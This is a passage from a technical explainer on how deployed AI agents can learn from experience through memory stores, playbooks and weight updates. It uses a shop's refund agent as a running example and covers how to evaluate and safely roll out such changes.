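A simple version of this could score each lesson by multiplying its similarity to the request by (h + 1) / (n + 2), where the lesson has helped in h of the n episodes that used it. The fraction is the mean of the Beta distribution described earlier. A lesson with a similarity of 0.7 that helped 9 times out of 10 would score 0.58 and rank above one with a similarity of 0.8 that helped 2 times out of 10, which would score 0.20.

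Such scores can mislead because a lesson used mainly in difficult disputes will look worse than one used in easy approvals. The shop could correct for this by randomly withholding a lesson from some of the tickets that would have used it and comparing the results.

### What form a lesson should take

The shop could store its experience with late returns in several forms.

| Form | What the store might hold | Main drawback |
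|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Every step of a ticket that ended well | Long, and full of irrelevant detail |
| Case | The request, the agent's plan, and whether it worked | The agent has to work out the lesson itself |
| Workflow | "Look up {order}, read the delivery date, count the days, decide" | Needs a run that succeeded |
| Strategy | "Find out which date starts a deadline before counting" | May be too general to help |
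| Playbook entry | The delivery-date rule, with counts of how often it helped or harmed | The playbook needs upkeep as it grows |

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides what agents store from past runs roughly into records of what happened and advice on how to act. It argues that advice carries over better to new tasks, because a raw transcript can be noisy or tied to its original setting.

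*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for extracting workflows. The agent ran on GPT-4 and worked through WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. After each task, a model judged whether the agent had succeeded. If so, the agent extracted routines from the run and replaced specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" became "{product-name}". It could also build on earlier workflows. For example, after learning to find a place by name on a map site, it added steps for getting the place's zip code.

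An agent using workflows saved from past runs solved 35.5% of WebArena tasks. The comparison agent solved 23.5%, or 15.0% when it received web pages in the same format as the first agent. Many WebArena tasks are variations on a template, which makes saved workflows unusually useful. But on a subset with only one task from each template, the agent still solved 33.2% with workflows, compared with 20.5% without them.

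Workflows leave out what the agent could learn from failures. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model write short strategies after both successes and failures, again using a model judge to decide which runs had succeeded. Each strategy has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks, excluding map tasks, solved with each kind of memory.

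| What the agent stored | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Transcripts of successes | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Workflows from successes | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Strategies from successes and failures | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

Ouyang and colleagues designed the method that scored highest, but it did so with all three models. On the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using strategies from successful runs alone gave 46.5%, and adding failed runs raised this to 49.7%. Adding failed runs to the workflow method lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. This makes sense because following a workflow from a failed run repeats the steps that failed, while a strategy can include what to check next time.

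Comparing several attempts at the same task produced even better strategies. When the agent tried each shopping task five times and wrote its lessons from all five attempts together, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time. The shop could do this with old tickets in its sandbox, since it can't handle a live ticket five times.

The judge in these experiments was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges and found similar success rates when the judges were 70% to 90% accurate, though perfect judges worked best. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates errors, but a later experiment, described below, suggests an explanation less favorable to the method.

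The forms also differ in how fast the store grows. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that a workflow store grows with the variety of routines the agent meets rather than the number of tasks. ReasoningBank's store grows quickly with experience, so it takes up more of the model's input.

### Learning which cases to retrieve

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores cases for an agent that researches questions online. Each case holds the task, the agent's plan, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The simplest version retrieves the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new task.

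A second version trains a small separate network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it sees case c. After an episode with result r, which is 1 or 0, the network's loss is

−r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q).

If the network predicted a 0.8 probability of success, the loss is 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure, so an unexpected failure lowers the estimate for that case a lot. The language model stays frozen because the network only decides which cases the model receives.

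The agent needed very few cases. Across seven question-answering datasets, its average score from a model grader was 72.2% with no cases, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. Cases collected on four of the datasets also helped with unfamiliar kinds of questions, raising scores on the other three datasets by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

There is less evidence that the agent kept getting better as its store filled up. Over five rounds of learning, its score rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the trained network. But it also rose from 78.7% to 84.5% with no stored cases, so something else must have caused most of the increase. In the fifth round, the agent scored only 0.9 points higher with the trained network than with no cases, and 0.4 points higher with simple similarity search. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless present the rise as evidence that memory improves an agent over time.

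### Maintaining a playbook

Another approach is to keep the lessons in one organised document. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ACE that maintains a playbook of short entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters for how many times the agent marked it helpful or harmful.

ACE divides the work among three roles, which the same model can play. The Generator attempts the task and notes which playbook entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the transcript and extracts lessons. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code then adds them to the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

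This protects against what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They tested an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve simulated apps such as email. In this method, a model rewrites the entire memory after each task. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory.

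With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the Reflector had access to correct answers during training. Without those answers, ACE still reached 57.2% by using signals such as whether the agent's code ran. GEPA's prompts, tuned with correct answers, scored 46.4%.

ACE did worse when the agent had no reliable signal of success. On a task of labelling items in financial documents, learning during the test lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent never found out whether its labels were right. When it was given the correct labels, accuracy rose to 76.7%.

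A long playbook makes every request longer, but caching may limit the added cost. In a test with OpenAI's API, 91.8% of input tokens came from a cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%. Upkeep may be a bigger problem. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that ACE's public code only added entries and did no effective pruning, so it capped the playbook at 100 entries.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed instructions than with short summaries, whereas Memento's agent gained nothing from more than four cases. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. An AppWorld agent has to know the quirks of many tools, while Zhang and colleagues say that question-answering tasks such as HotpotQA often need only brief guidance. The refund desk has many rules and exceptions, so it is probably closer to AppWorld.

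### Learning from verdicts at a simulated bank

Most of these systems learned from correct answers, model judges or error messages. The banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent could learn from accurate verdicts alone. The agent attempted all 97 tasks once before starting the second round, and each learning condition began with an empty store. The table shows how many tasks it solved in each round with Mistral Large.

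| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Verdicts | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Verdicts and corrections | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 | 32 |

The overall success rates given earlier are averages over all four rounds, including the first, when the store held few useful lessons. By the fourth round, the agent that learned from verdicts solved twice as many tasks as the agent with no memory, and the agent that also had corrections solved more than three times as many.

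Corrections had a similar effect on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, which succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without memory and 39.7% with corrections. Tablan and colleagues didn't test this model with verdicts alone because of the cost.

A failure verdict doesn't reveal the right action, so when the agent failed and received no correction, Tablan and colleagues let it write only a warning of the form "WHEN this situation occurs, do NOT take this action". They instructed it not to guess what would have worked.

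Even the warning can be wrong if the agent misidentifies the step that caused the failure. After the grinder ticket, it might write "do NOT close the ticket after a refusal" and repeat its actual mistake, which was counting from the wrong date.

Without memory, the agent never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 5 of these at least once when it learned from verdicts, and 22 when it learned from corrections. Part of this could be luck. Of the 13 tasks the agent solved without memory, it solved 8 only once in four attempts, so a second run without memory would probably have solved a few of the 84 too. The 5 are therefore weak evidence that learning from verdicts helped, but 22 is too many to explain by luck.

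The two kinds of feedback also differed in how well the agent retained what it learned. After solving a task, the agent that learned from verdicts alone solved it again in the next round 88% of the time (23 of 26), compared with 65% (28 of 43) for the agent that also had corrections. The rate for the agent with no memory was 61% (11 of 18), because some tasks were easy for it.

One reason for the gap is that corrections helped the agent solve harder tasks. On the 22 newly solved tasks, it followed a success with another only 13 times out of 23, and it solved 13 of the 22 only once. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, because on tasks that the agent could sometimes solve without memory, it repeated its successes 15 times out of 20 with corrections and 20 times out of 22 with verdicts. It may also be harder to follow a rule copied from someone else's solution than to repeat actions that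 have already worked.

The improvement does not show up in the benchmark's strictest measure, which counts only tasks that the agent solves in all four attempts. There were three such tasks in each condition. A task does not count if the agent fails it once, learns the rule and then solves it three times.

These figures have the same limits noted earlier. They come from single runs with perfect verdicts, carried out by a company testing its own product. The shop would have to write its lessons from saved transcripts about two weeks after each ticket, and some of its verdicts would be wrong.

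### Did the agent learn rules or store answers?

Because the agent met each task four times, it might simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. First, the agent never saw a task's hidden description. It saw only a conversation with a simulated customer, which went differently each time, so it had to recognise when a stored rule applied.

Lessons written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it could read the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 6.4% on its own and 23.7% in the fourth round with its own corrections. Mistral's store raised Sonnet's success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%, even though Mistral was by far the weaker model. The stores were read-only in these tests, so neither model could add lessons of its own.

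How much each model benefited depended on how much the other had solved. Sonnet's store covered 49 tasks that Mistral had never solved without memory, while Mistral's covered only 7 that Sonnet had never solved. On those tasks, each model succeeded in about 31% of its attempts, although Sonnet's figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 7 tasks.

Lessons written by one model also helped another, so their usefulness didn't depend on one model's way of writing notes. They could still have helped by storing answers, because both models worked on the same 97 tasks and a list of correct answers would help any model that could read it. When given corrections, the agent copied the decisive actions and values word for word from the verified solution.

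A stronger test would use tasks the agent had never seen. The closest thing in this experiment is the first round, where memory gave no clear benefit. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure learning on new kinds of tasks, and say they target situations that recur. That could still be valuable for the refund desk. If 50 customers a month have the grinder problem, one stored answer, applied correctly, would help all of them.

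### Do agents use the lessons they retrieve?

An agent given a memory store can improve without making much use of its contents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by damaging the stored text and checking whether the agents' success rates changed. They shuffled the steps in old transcripts, substituted transcripts of unrelated tasks, or deleted everything but the heading. They also damaged distilled lessons, for example by changing key actions, substituting irrelevant advice, or replacing all the words with meaningless symbols.

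The tests covered four memory systems and nine benchmarks. Damaging the transcripts usually lowered success rates substantially, while damaging the distilled lessons often made little difference. Larger versions of the Qwen3 model solved more tasks but showed the same pattern, as did newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The agents might have ignored the distilled lessons because they could rely on transcripts instead. To check, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which stores only distilled lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success rates on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but corrupting them, or even replacing them with symbols, had almost no effect and sometimes helped slightly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having extra text in the prompt, regardless of its content. This could also explain why ReasoningBank worked about as well with a 70% accurate judge as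 with a 90% accurate one, since mistakes in the lessons matter little if the agent isn't following them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes. Many distilled lessons are too vague to affect a decision. Models give more weight to the latest steps of the current task than to retrieved advice. And on some tasks, mainly factual questions, models' existing knowledge is enough without past experience.

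Lessons can also cause failures. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that agents solved without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, 79% of these failures happened because a lesson distracted the agent from what the user wanted. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half happened because the agent accepted a lesson's suggested conclusion without checking it.

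In the banking experiment, by contrast, the content of the lessons mattered. Both learning conditions gave the agent written rules, but it did much better when the rules came from corrections. Those rules named exact actions and values that the model could not have guessed, while a typical ReasoningBank strategy gives more general advice. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend writing specific lessons that the agent can act on, and retrieving them when needed instead of adding them to every prompt.

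For the shop, "count from the delivery date in the order record" is therefore a better lesson than "be careful with deadlines". The shop could also repeat the experiment in its sandbox by running the agent on some old tickets with irrelevant lessons. If the agent does just as well with those, the real lessons aren't helping much.

### Revising the store between sessions

A store that only grows will collect duplicates and contradictions. In May 2026, Anthropic added a feature called dreaming to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. Dreaming reorganises an agent's memory between sessions. Anthropic announced the feature at its Code with Claude developer conference (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it is still a research preview.

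To use the feature described in Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, a developer submits an existing memory store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicate entries, replaces outdated or contradicted ones with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The developer can tell the model what to focus on or leave unchanged, but must edit individual entries separately.

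The model writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. Keeping the old store matters because a model that reorganises a whole store could lose details, as happened with Dynamic Cheatsheet. The shop could compare the two stores, replay some old tickets with each, and discard the new one if it does worse. If each ticket were one session, the shop would need at least ten of these jobs to cover a week's 1,000 tickets.

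Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. According to the announcement, dreaming can find patterns no single agent would see, such as mistakes that several agents keep making. It also reports that task completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that uses the service for legal work. It doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks, so the figure is little help in predicting the shop's results.

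The memory consists of files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes access controls and audit logs for them. In its example, agents have read-only access to a company-wide store but can read and edit stores for individual users. The shop could similarly keep its refund policy in a read-only store and let the agent write lessons in another.

Dreaming doesn't take outcome verdicts as a separate input. If a customer reopens a ticket a week after the session ended, the transcript won't show it. The grinder ticket would look like an ordinary completed refusal. If many tickets contained the same mistake, the model could record counting from the order date as the agent's normal practice. To prevent this, the shop would have to add the late verdicts to the memory store before each job.

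## Testing whether the system has learned and whether to accept a change

After a few months, the shop might have a long list of lessons and a rising success rate without knowing whether the lessons helped. To find out, it has to compare its agent with one that has no experience. The shop might also have to decide whether to use a new instruction, such as the delivery-date rule, with real customers. Before it does, it has to compare the new version of the agent with the one already running and check that nothing else has broken.

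### Why a rising success rate can mislead

Suppose an agent resolves 80% of easy tickets and 40% of hard ones, and does not learn. In January, half the tickets are hard and the agent resolves 60% overall. By March, only a fifth are hard and it resolves 72%. On a chart, this rise would look like learning. If the tickets became harder while the agent improved, the chart could stay flat.

Comparing the system with a stateless baseline removes this problem because an easy month raises both versions' scores. For example, in the Memento experiment described earlier, the agent's score rose at least as much with no stored cases as with a trained memory.

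The baseline should have the same model, prompt, tools and budget as the learning agent. Both versions can handle the same old tickets in the sandbox, but a live ticket can go to only one of them, so the shop would have to assign live tickets at random. If it gave 5% of them to a copy without memory, it would have about 1,300 baseline results after half a year and could measure the gain to within about 2.7 percentage points.

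### Scoring each ticket before learning from it

As in the LARC replay described earlier, the agent should handle ticket 500 using only lessons from verdicts that had arrived by the time that ticket came in. If the agent saw the correction for ticket 500 and then tried the ticket again, the test would mostly measure its ability to copy the correction.

The order of the tickets also affects the results. A lesson about delivery dates can help with many later tickets if the agent learns it on the first day, but with none if it learns it on the last. The shop should therefore replay the tickets in several shuffled orders and average the results. It shouldn't shuffle tickets across a policy change, though, because the agent could then learn March's rules before handling January's tickets.

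The banking benchmark's strictest measure requires success in all four trials. This is a sensible test of whether a finished agent is reliable, but it hides any learning that follows a failed trial.

The measure can even rank the worse agent higher. Suppose one agent never learns and has a 50% chance of passing each trial. It would pass all four trials on about six of 100 tasks. Another agent always fails the first trial and passes the other three, so its average success rate is 75%, but it never passes all four. Reporting each round separately shows the difference. To test reliability as well, the shop can stop the agent from adding lessons and then run four new trials.

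### Measuring the gain in six kinds of work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) is a set of 301 problems for testing whether agents improve with experience. The problems cover six domains: fixing software bugs, monitoring radio channels, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. In each domain, the problems share hidden structure that a model could not know from its training, such as an opponent's betting habits. Without such structure, a stronger model could look like a better learner just because it knew more at the start.

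In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for one product group and in dollars for the others. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0, so an agent that remembers how the database works can score higher.

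After question 20, a database migration adds a new price column beside the old one, splits some dates into years and months, and renames a table. Some of the agent's earlier knowledge is now wrong, and nobody tells it which parts.

Raw gains are hard to compare across tasks because an agent that already scores 90% has less room to improve than one that scores 20%. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room available:

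normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without).

On the database task, the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned an average total of 22.05 out of 40 points with its experience and 8.20 without it. Its normalised gain was (22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20), or 43.6%.

A normalised gain can't replace the ordinary success rate. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% has the same normalised gain, 50%, as one that goes from 20% to 60%, but the second change would resolve eight times as many extra tickets. A very poor baseline can also make a gain look impressive. On the survival task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest raw gain of the 12 systems and the lowest score. Even with its notes, its estimates were worse than the study's average applied to every group of patients.

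Memory can also make a system perform worse. Over 120 hands of poker, the same notepad system won about 115 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) when it kept notes from hand to hand, and about 317 when it started every hand without them. Without that comparison, the 115 would have looked respectable, since several other systems won less than 100.

### Full histories and dedicated memory systems

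Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times on each task, usually shuffling the problems between planned changes. They made an exception for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because of its cost. The simplest form of memory kept the full history in the model's context. The alternatives included a notepad that the agent maintained, the ACE playbook described earlier, and Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant.

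Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists the same 12 systems as the paper, and none uses a model released after April 2026. Some of its figures differ from the paper's, so the table gives both.

| System | Model | Normalised gain, paper | Normalised gain, leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
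| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain in the paper and is tied for the highest on the leaderboard. ACE had one of the lowest gains and cost the most. Its gain was practically zero on the radio task, which rewards an agent for remembering channels that have gone quiet.

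Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE and the notepad but not for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain was about the same as the full history's gain in the paper and higher on the leaderboard, at the same cost.

The shop couldn't keep a full history for long anyway. The benchmark's sequences contain 12 to 120 problems, while the shop handles 1,000 tickets a week. Even if a few weeks of transcripts fitted into the model's context, each new ticket would cost more to process than the last.

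The small differences in the table are also uncertain. Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once, and their error margins don't include the baselines' random variation. On the software task, the baselines for the five systems using GPT-5.4 ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 points out of 19, although no baseline had any experience to draw on. That 1.9-point difference is larger than most of the gains on the task. The shop should run its baseline as often as its learning agent.

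### Recognising old tasks and solving new ones

An agent might do better on a familiar ticket because it remembers the answer or because it has learned a rule. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) designed a test that prevents an agent from reusing answers. It uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver must work out a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The agent meets 25 rules eight times each, often after a long gap and always with a new grid. Similarly, the shop's December return window might matter every winter, but for different orders.

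The agent can request an example of the rule or submit an answer, and it learns only whether the answer is right. It loses one point for each example and each wrong answer, and is limited to eight of each. If it fails the puzzle, it loses the full 16 points however it failed, so giving up never loses fewer points than asking for help.

Measuring the resources an agent uses matters when it already succeeds nearly every time. The model GLM-5.3 Flash solved almost all the puzzles with or without memory, so memory could barely raise its success rate. Even after it had met every rule, it used 13.6% of the budget on each puzzle it solved with memory, compared with 17.5% without. An agent that remembered every rule would have used none. The refund desk could likewise count tool calls and requests for help from staff.

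After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze everything the agent had saved and gave it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One test used the familiar rules with new grids, and the other used rules that were new to the agent. They measured how much less of its budget the agent used than a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle. If the copy used 40% of its budget and the agent used 30%, the reduction would be 25%.

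Another experiment tested a simple cache as memory, which stores purchased examples and shows them again for free. On familiar rules, the cache saved 37% with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and 44% with GLM-5.3 Flash. The agent framework prime-agent, with its standard settings, saved nothing measurable with Qwen and 25% with GLM. An agent can therefore do better than a copy with no memory but worse than a simple cache, so the shop should compare its memory system with both.

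Reading the stored files explained much of the failure. With GLM, prime-agent had saved a written rule for every puzzle type. But it showed the model only six entries per puzzle and chose them before it knew which puzzle was coming, so the right rule reached the model on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it would have helped. Another framework, hermes-agent, loaded its saved advice every time, but the advice was too general to help.

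When Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it, GLM's saving on familiar rules rose to 74%. On unfamiliar rules, no method that relied on stored notes or programs produced a measurable saving, so the agents had only become better at recognising old tasks.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* separately tests whether a system can recall what it has learned, replace an outdated fact, combine a new fact with older knowledge, and recognise what it doesn't know. Systems that retrieve information and systems that train on it both failed in systematic ways.

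A baseline can also be unfairly weak. With its memory wiped, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles inside prime-agent but 31 in a simpler setup without the framework's tools. After Lenton and colleagues updated its weights using GLM's replies, it solved 47 to 52 inside prime-agent. The improvement is 29 to 34 puzzles over the prime-agent baseline but only 16 to 21 over the simpler setup, because some of the training only taught Qwen to use the framework. If the shop's memory system requires a complicated prompt, the shop should also compare it with a plain agent without that prompt.

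### Anthropic's research on agent memory

Newer models may learn better than those on the leaderboard. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that Anthropic tested several models on the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Sonnet 4.6 saved unchecked guesses. Opus 5 was the first to save rules it had checked, along with past answers and warnings about traps, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 benefited substantially from their memory.

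Anthropic also had its models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. In 10,000 steps, the older model Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one of the game's badges, while Fable 5 kept about ten files and won four. The two models differ in much more than their notes, so this comparison doesn't show how much the better notes helped. To measure that, each model would have to play with and without its memory.

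A comparison within one model is more informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that more explicit memory instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's experiments. Stronger models often did better with broad goals. 杨 reports that memory helped less when models were forced to record only failures. The shop should therefore repeat its memory tests whenever it changes models.

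Anthropic also tested whether organising documents into a linked wiki improves on search alone. On 25 questions about company documents, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a wiki and search, and 53% with search alone, according to PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). On a task where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki didn't clearly help, and building and maintaining it took extra computation. PyTorchKR also cautions that Anthropic's experiments used different models, data and scoring, so the results don't show which memory design is best.

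### A procedure for accepting one change

Even if experience helps on average, a particular lesson or instruction can do harm. The shop could handle each proposed change like this:

1. Hold it back. Save the change as a new version of the whole configuration, including a copy of the memory store, and write down what it should improve.
2. Replay old tickets in the sandbox with the current version and the new one.
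3. Run a fixed set of regression and safety tests.
4. Release the new version to a small random share of customers, and then to a larger share.
5. Keep the old version ready, with limits agreed in advance for going back to it.

An agent can write hundreds of lessons in a week, too many to test one by one. The shop could keep new lessons in a separate store and treat each month's batch as one change. If a batch does badly in replay, testing each half separately would help find the lesson responsible.

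### Replaying old tickets

The replay should include tickets the change is meant to fix, similar tickets the agent already handled correctly, and a random sample of everything else. It should leave out tickets the shop used to write the change. Staff have to judge the decisions because scoring them by whether they match the agent's past actions would reward it for repeating old mistakes.

Running both versions on the same tickets makes small samples more informative. Suppose staff review 200 tickets. Both versions get the same 130 right and the same 40 wrong. The new version also gets 22 right that the old one got wrong, and gets 8 wrong that the old one got right. The success rate is 69% for the old version and 76% for the new one.

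If the two versions had handled separate groups of 200 tickets, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time. Because both handled the same tickets, the shop can set aside the 170 on which they agree and compare the versions on the other 30. If the versions were equally good, those 30 would behave like coin flips and split 22 to 8 or more unevenly about 1.6% of the time. Staff should also read the eight tickets that the change broke, because they may share a cause that a small edit could fix.

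### Regression and safety tests

A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. For the refund agent, one test might be a December order returned after 50 days, which the 60-day window allows. Another might be an order delivered in June and returned 40 days later, which the agent should refuse. When the shop fixes a serious mistake, it can add that case to its set of tests.

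Safety tests cover actions the agent must never take, such as paying a refund to the wrong customer, revealing someone's address or obeying an instruction hidden in a product review. The shop should keep these results separate from the average success rate. Otherwise, a three-point improvement on ordinary tickets could hide a new way to steal refunds. The model that proposes changes shouldn't be able to edit the tests or see their exact contents.

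A perfect result can still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 tests, this chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

So even after 50 passes in a row, the shop can't rule out with 95% confidence a failure rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, if 100 tickets a week contained an attempt to trick the agent, about six would succeed. A version with a 2% failure rate would pass all 50 tests 36% of the time.

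If a system passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. The tests also have to resemble real cases and differ from one another, because passing fifty rewordings of one trick shows little about how the system handles other tricks. For the most serious failures, a restriction in the code, such as a maximum refund without staff approval, gives better protection than a long run of passes.

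### Releasing the change gradually

In the live comparison, the shop should randomly assign customers rather than tickets to the two versions, so that someone who writes three times gets the same version each time. The two versions also need separate memory stores, or lessons from one would affect the other. Sharing a store can also damage it. Lorica describes an Anthropic test in which several agents updated one table of contract terms at the same time and kept only 41 of the 57 facts they needed.

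Starting with 5% of customers limits the damage from a bad change. If the new version's resolution rate is 20 percentage points lower, it causes about 10 extra failures a week, instead of the 200 a full rollout would cause. Two weeks at 5% would produce about 100 tickets, which is usually enough to detect a drop of 14 points or more once the verdicts arrive. Some problems show up sooner, such as a jump in the amount refunded per ticket.

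A 5% share is too small to measure modest improvements. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 65% one would take about 15 weeks, compared with the three weeks calculated earlier for an even split. If the first stage reveals no serious problem, the shop could raise the share to half and run the comparison for three weeks. It would then wait another 14 days for the last tickets to count as closed.

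### Why early checking produces false wins

If the shop checks the results every few days during those weeks and adopts the new version as soon as it appears to be winning, the risk of a false alarm will be higher than the usual 5%. That limit applies to a single check at a planned time. The measured difference moves up and down as tickets arrive, so every extra check is another chance to see it when it favors the new version by luck.

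If two versions are equally good and the shop checks five times at equal intervals, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. With ten checks the chance is about 19%, and with 20 it is about 25%. Half of these false alarms favour the new version. If the shop tested 20 changes a year that had no effect and checked each one ten times, it would adopt about two of them. If it checked each one only once, it would adopt about one every two years. Stopping when the results happen to look good also makes real improvements look larger than they are.

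The simplest solution is to set the number of tickets in advance and wait for all their verdicts before deciding. If the shop wants ten chances to stop early, it can use a stricter threshold of about 1% at each check, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5% but requires more tickets to confirm a real improvement. Wrongly stopping a good change usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous one in place, so the shop can look for dangerous failures every day and still wait until the planned end before concluding that the change is an improvement.

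### Rolling back a learning system

For a system with memory, restoring the old prompt may not be enough to undo a change. Suppose the new version runs for three weeks, learns to approve nearly every late return, and saves that as a rule. If the shop restores the old prompt but keeps the saved memory, the old version will read the same rule and may make the same mistake.

The shop therefore needs to save the prompt, code, tools, model version and memory store together, and label each lesson with the version that wrote it and the tickets it came from. Then it can restore the old memory store, check the lessons from the three weeks, and add back the useful ones. It should practise the restore before the release, since an untested backup may not work. A rollback can't recover refunds the agent has already paid, so the new version should start with a lower payment limit than the old one.

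## Comparison with updating the model's weights

So far the shop has left the model's weights unchanged and stored each lesson as text or code. It could instead train the model to count from the delivery date, so that no prompt has to include that rule. In offline retraining, a team trains a new version of the model on old tickets, tests it and releases it, perhaps every few months. In online training, the system updates the weights during deployment as verdicts arrive.

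Online training usually changes only a small adapter attached to the original weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table, a rank-32 adapter has 262,144 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA mostly beat in the comparison described earlier, needs only a score for each attempt. Suppose the agent handles the grinder ticket 16 times in the sandbox and approves the refund four times. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. In the standard form that *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes, attempt i with reward r_i gets the advantage

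A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards).

Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities.

If all 16 attempts fail, none scores above the average, so GRPO gets no training signal. GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a success reinforces its wasted steps along with the useful ones. It needs many attempts to distinguish the useful steps from the wasted ones.

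### Stored transcripts and weight updates on the same tasks

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of learning. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on 109 tasks from four environments: 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, 21 file-handling tasks in AppWorld, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory called ScienceWorld, and 44 faulty queries to a financial database. They ran each set of tasks in five random orders.

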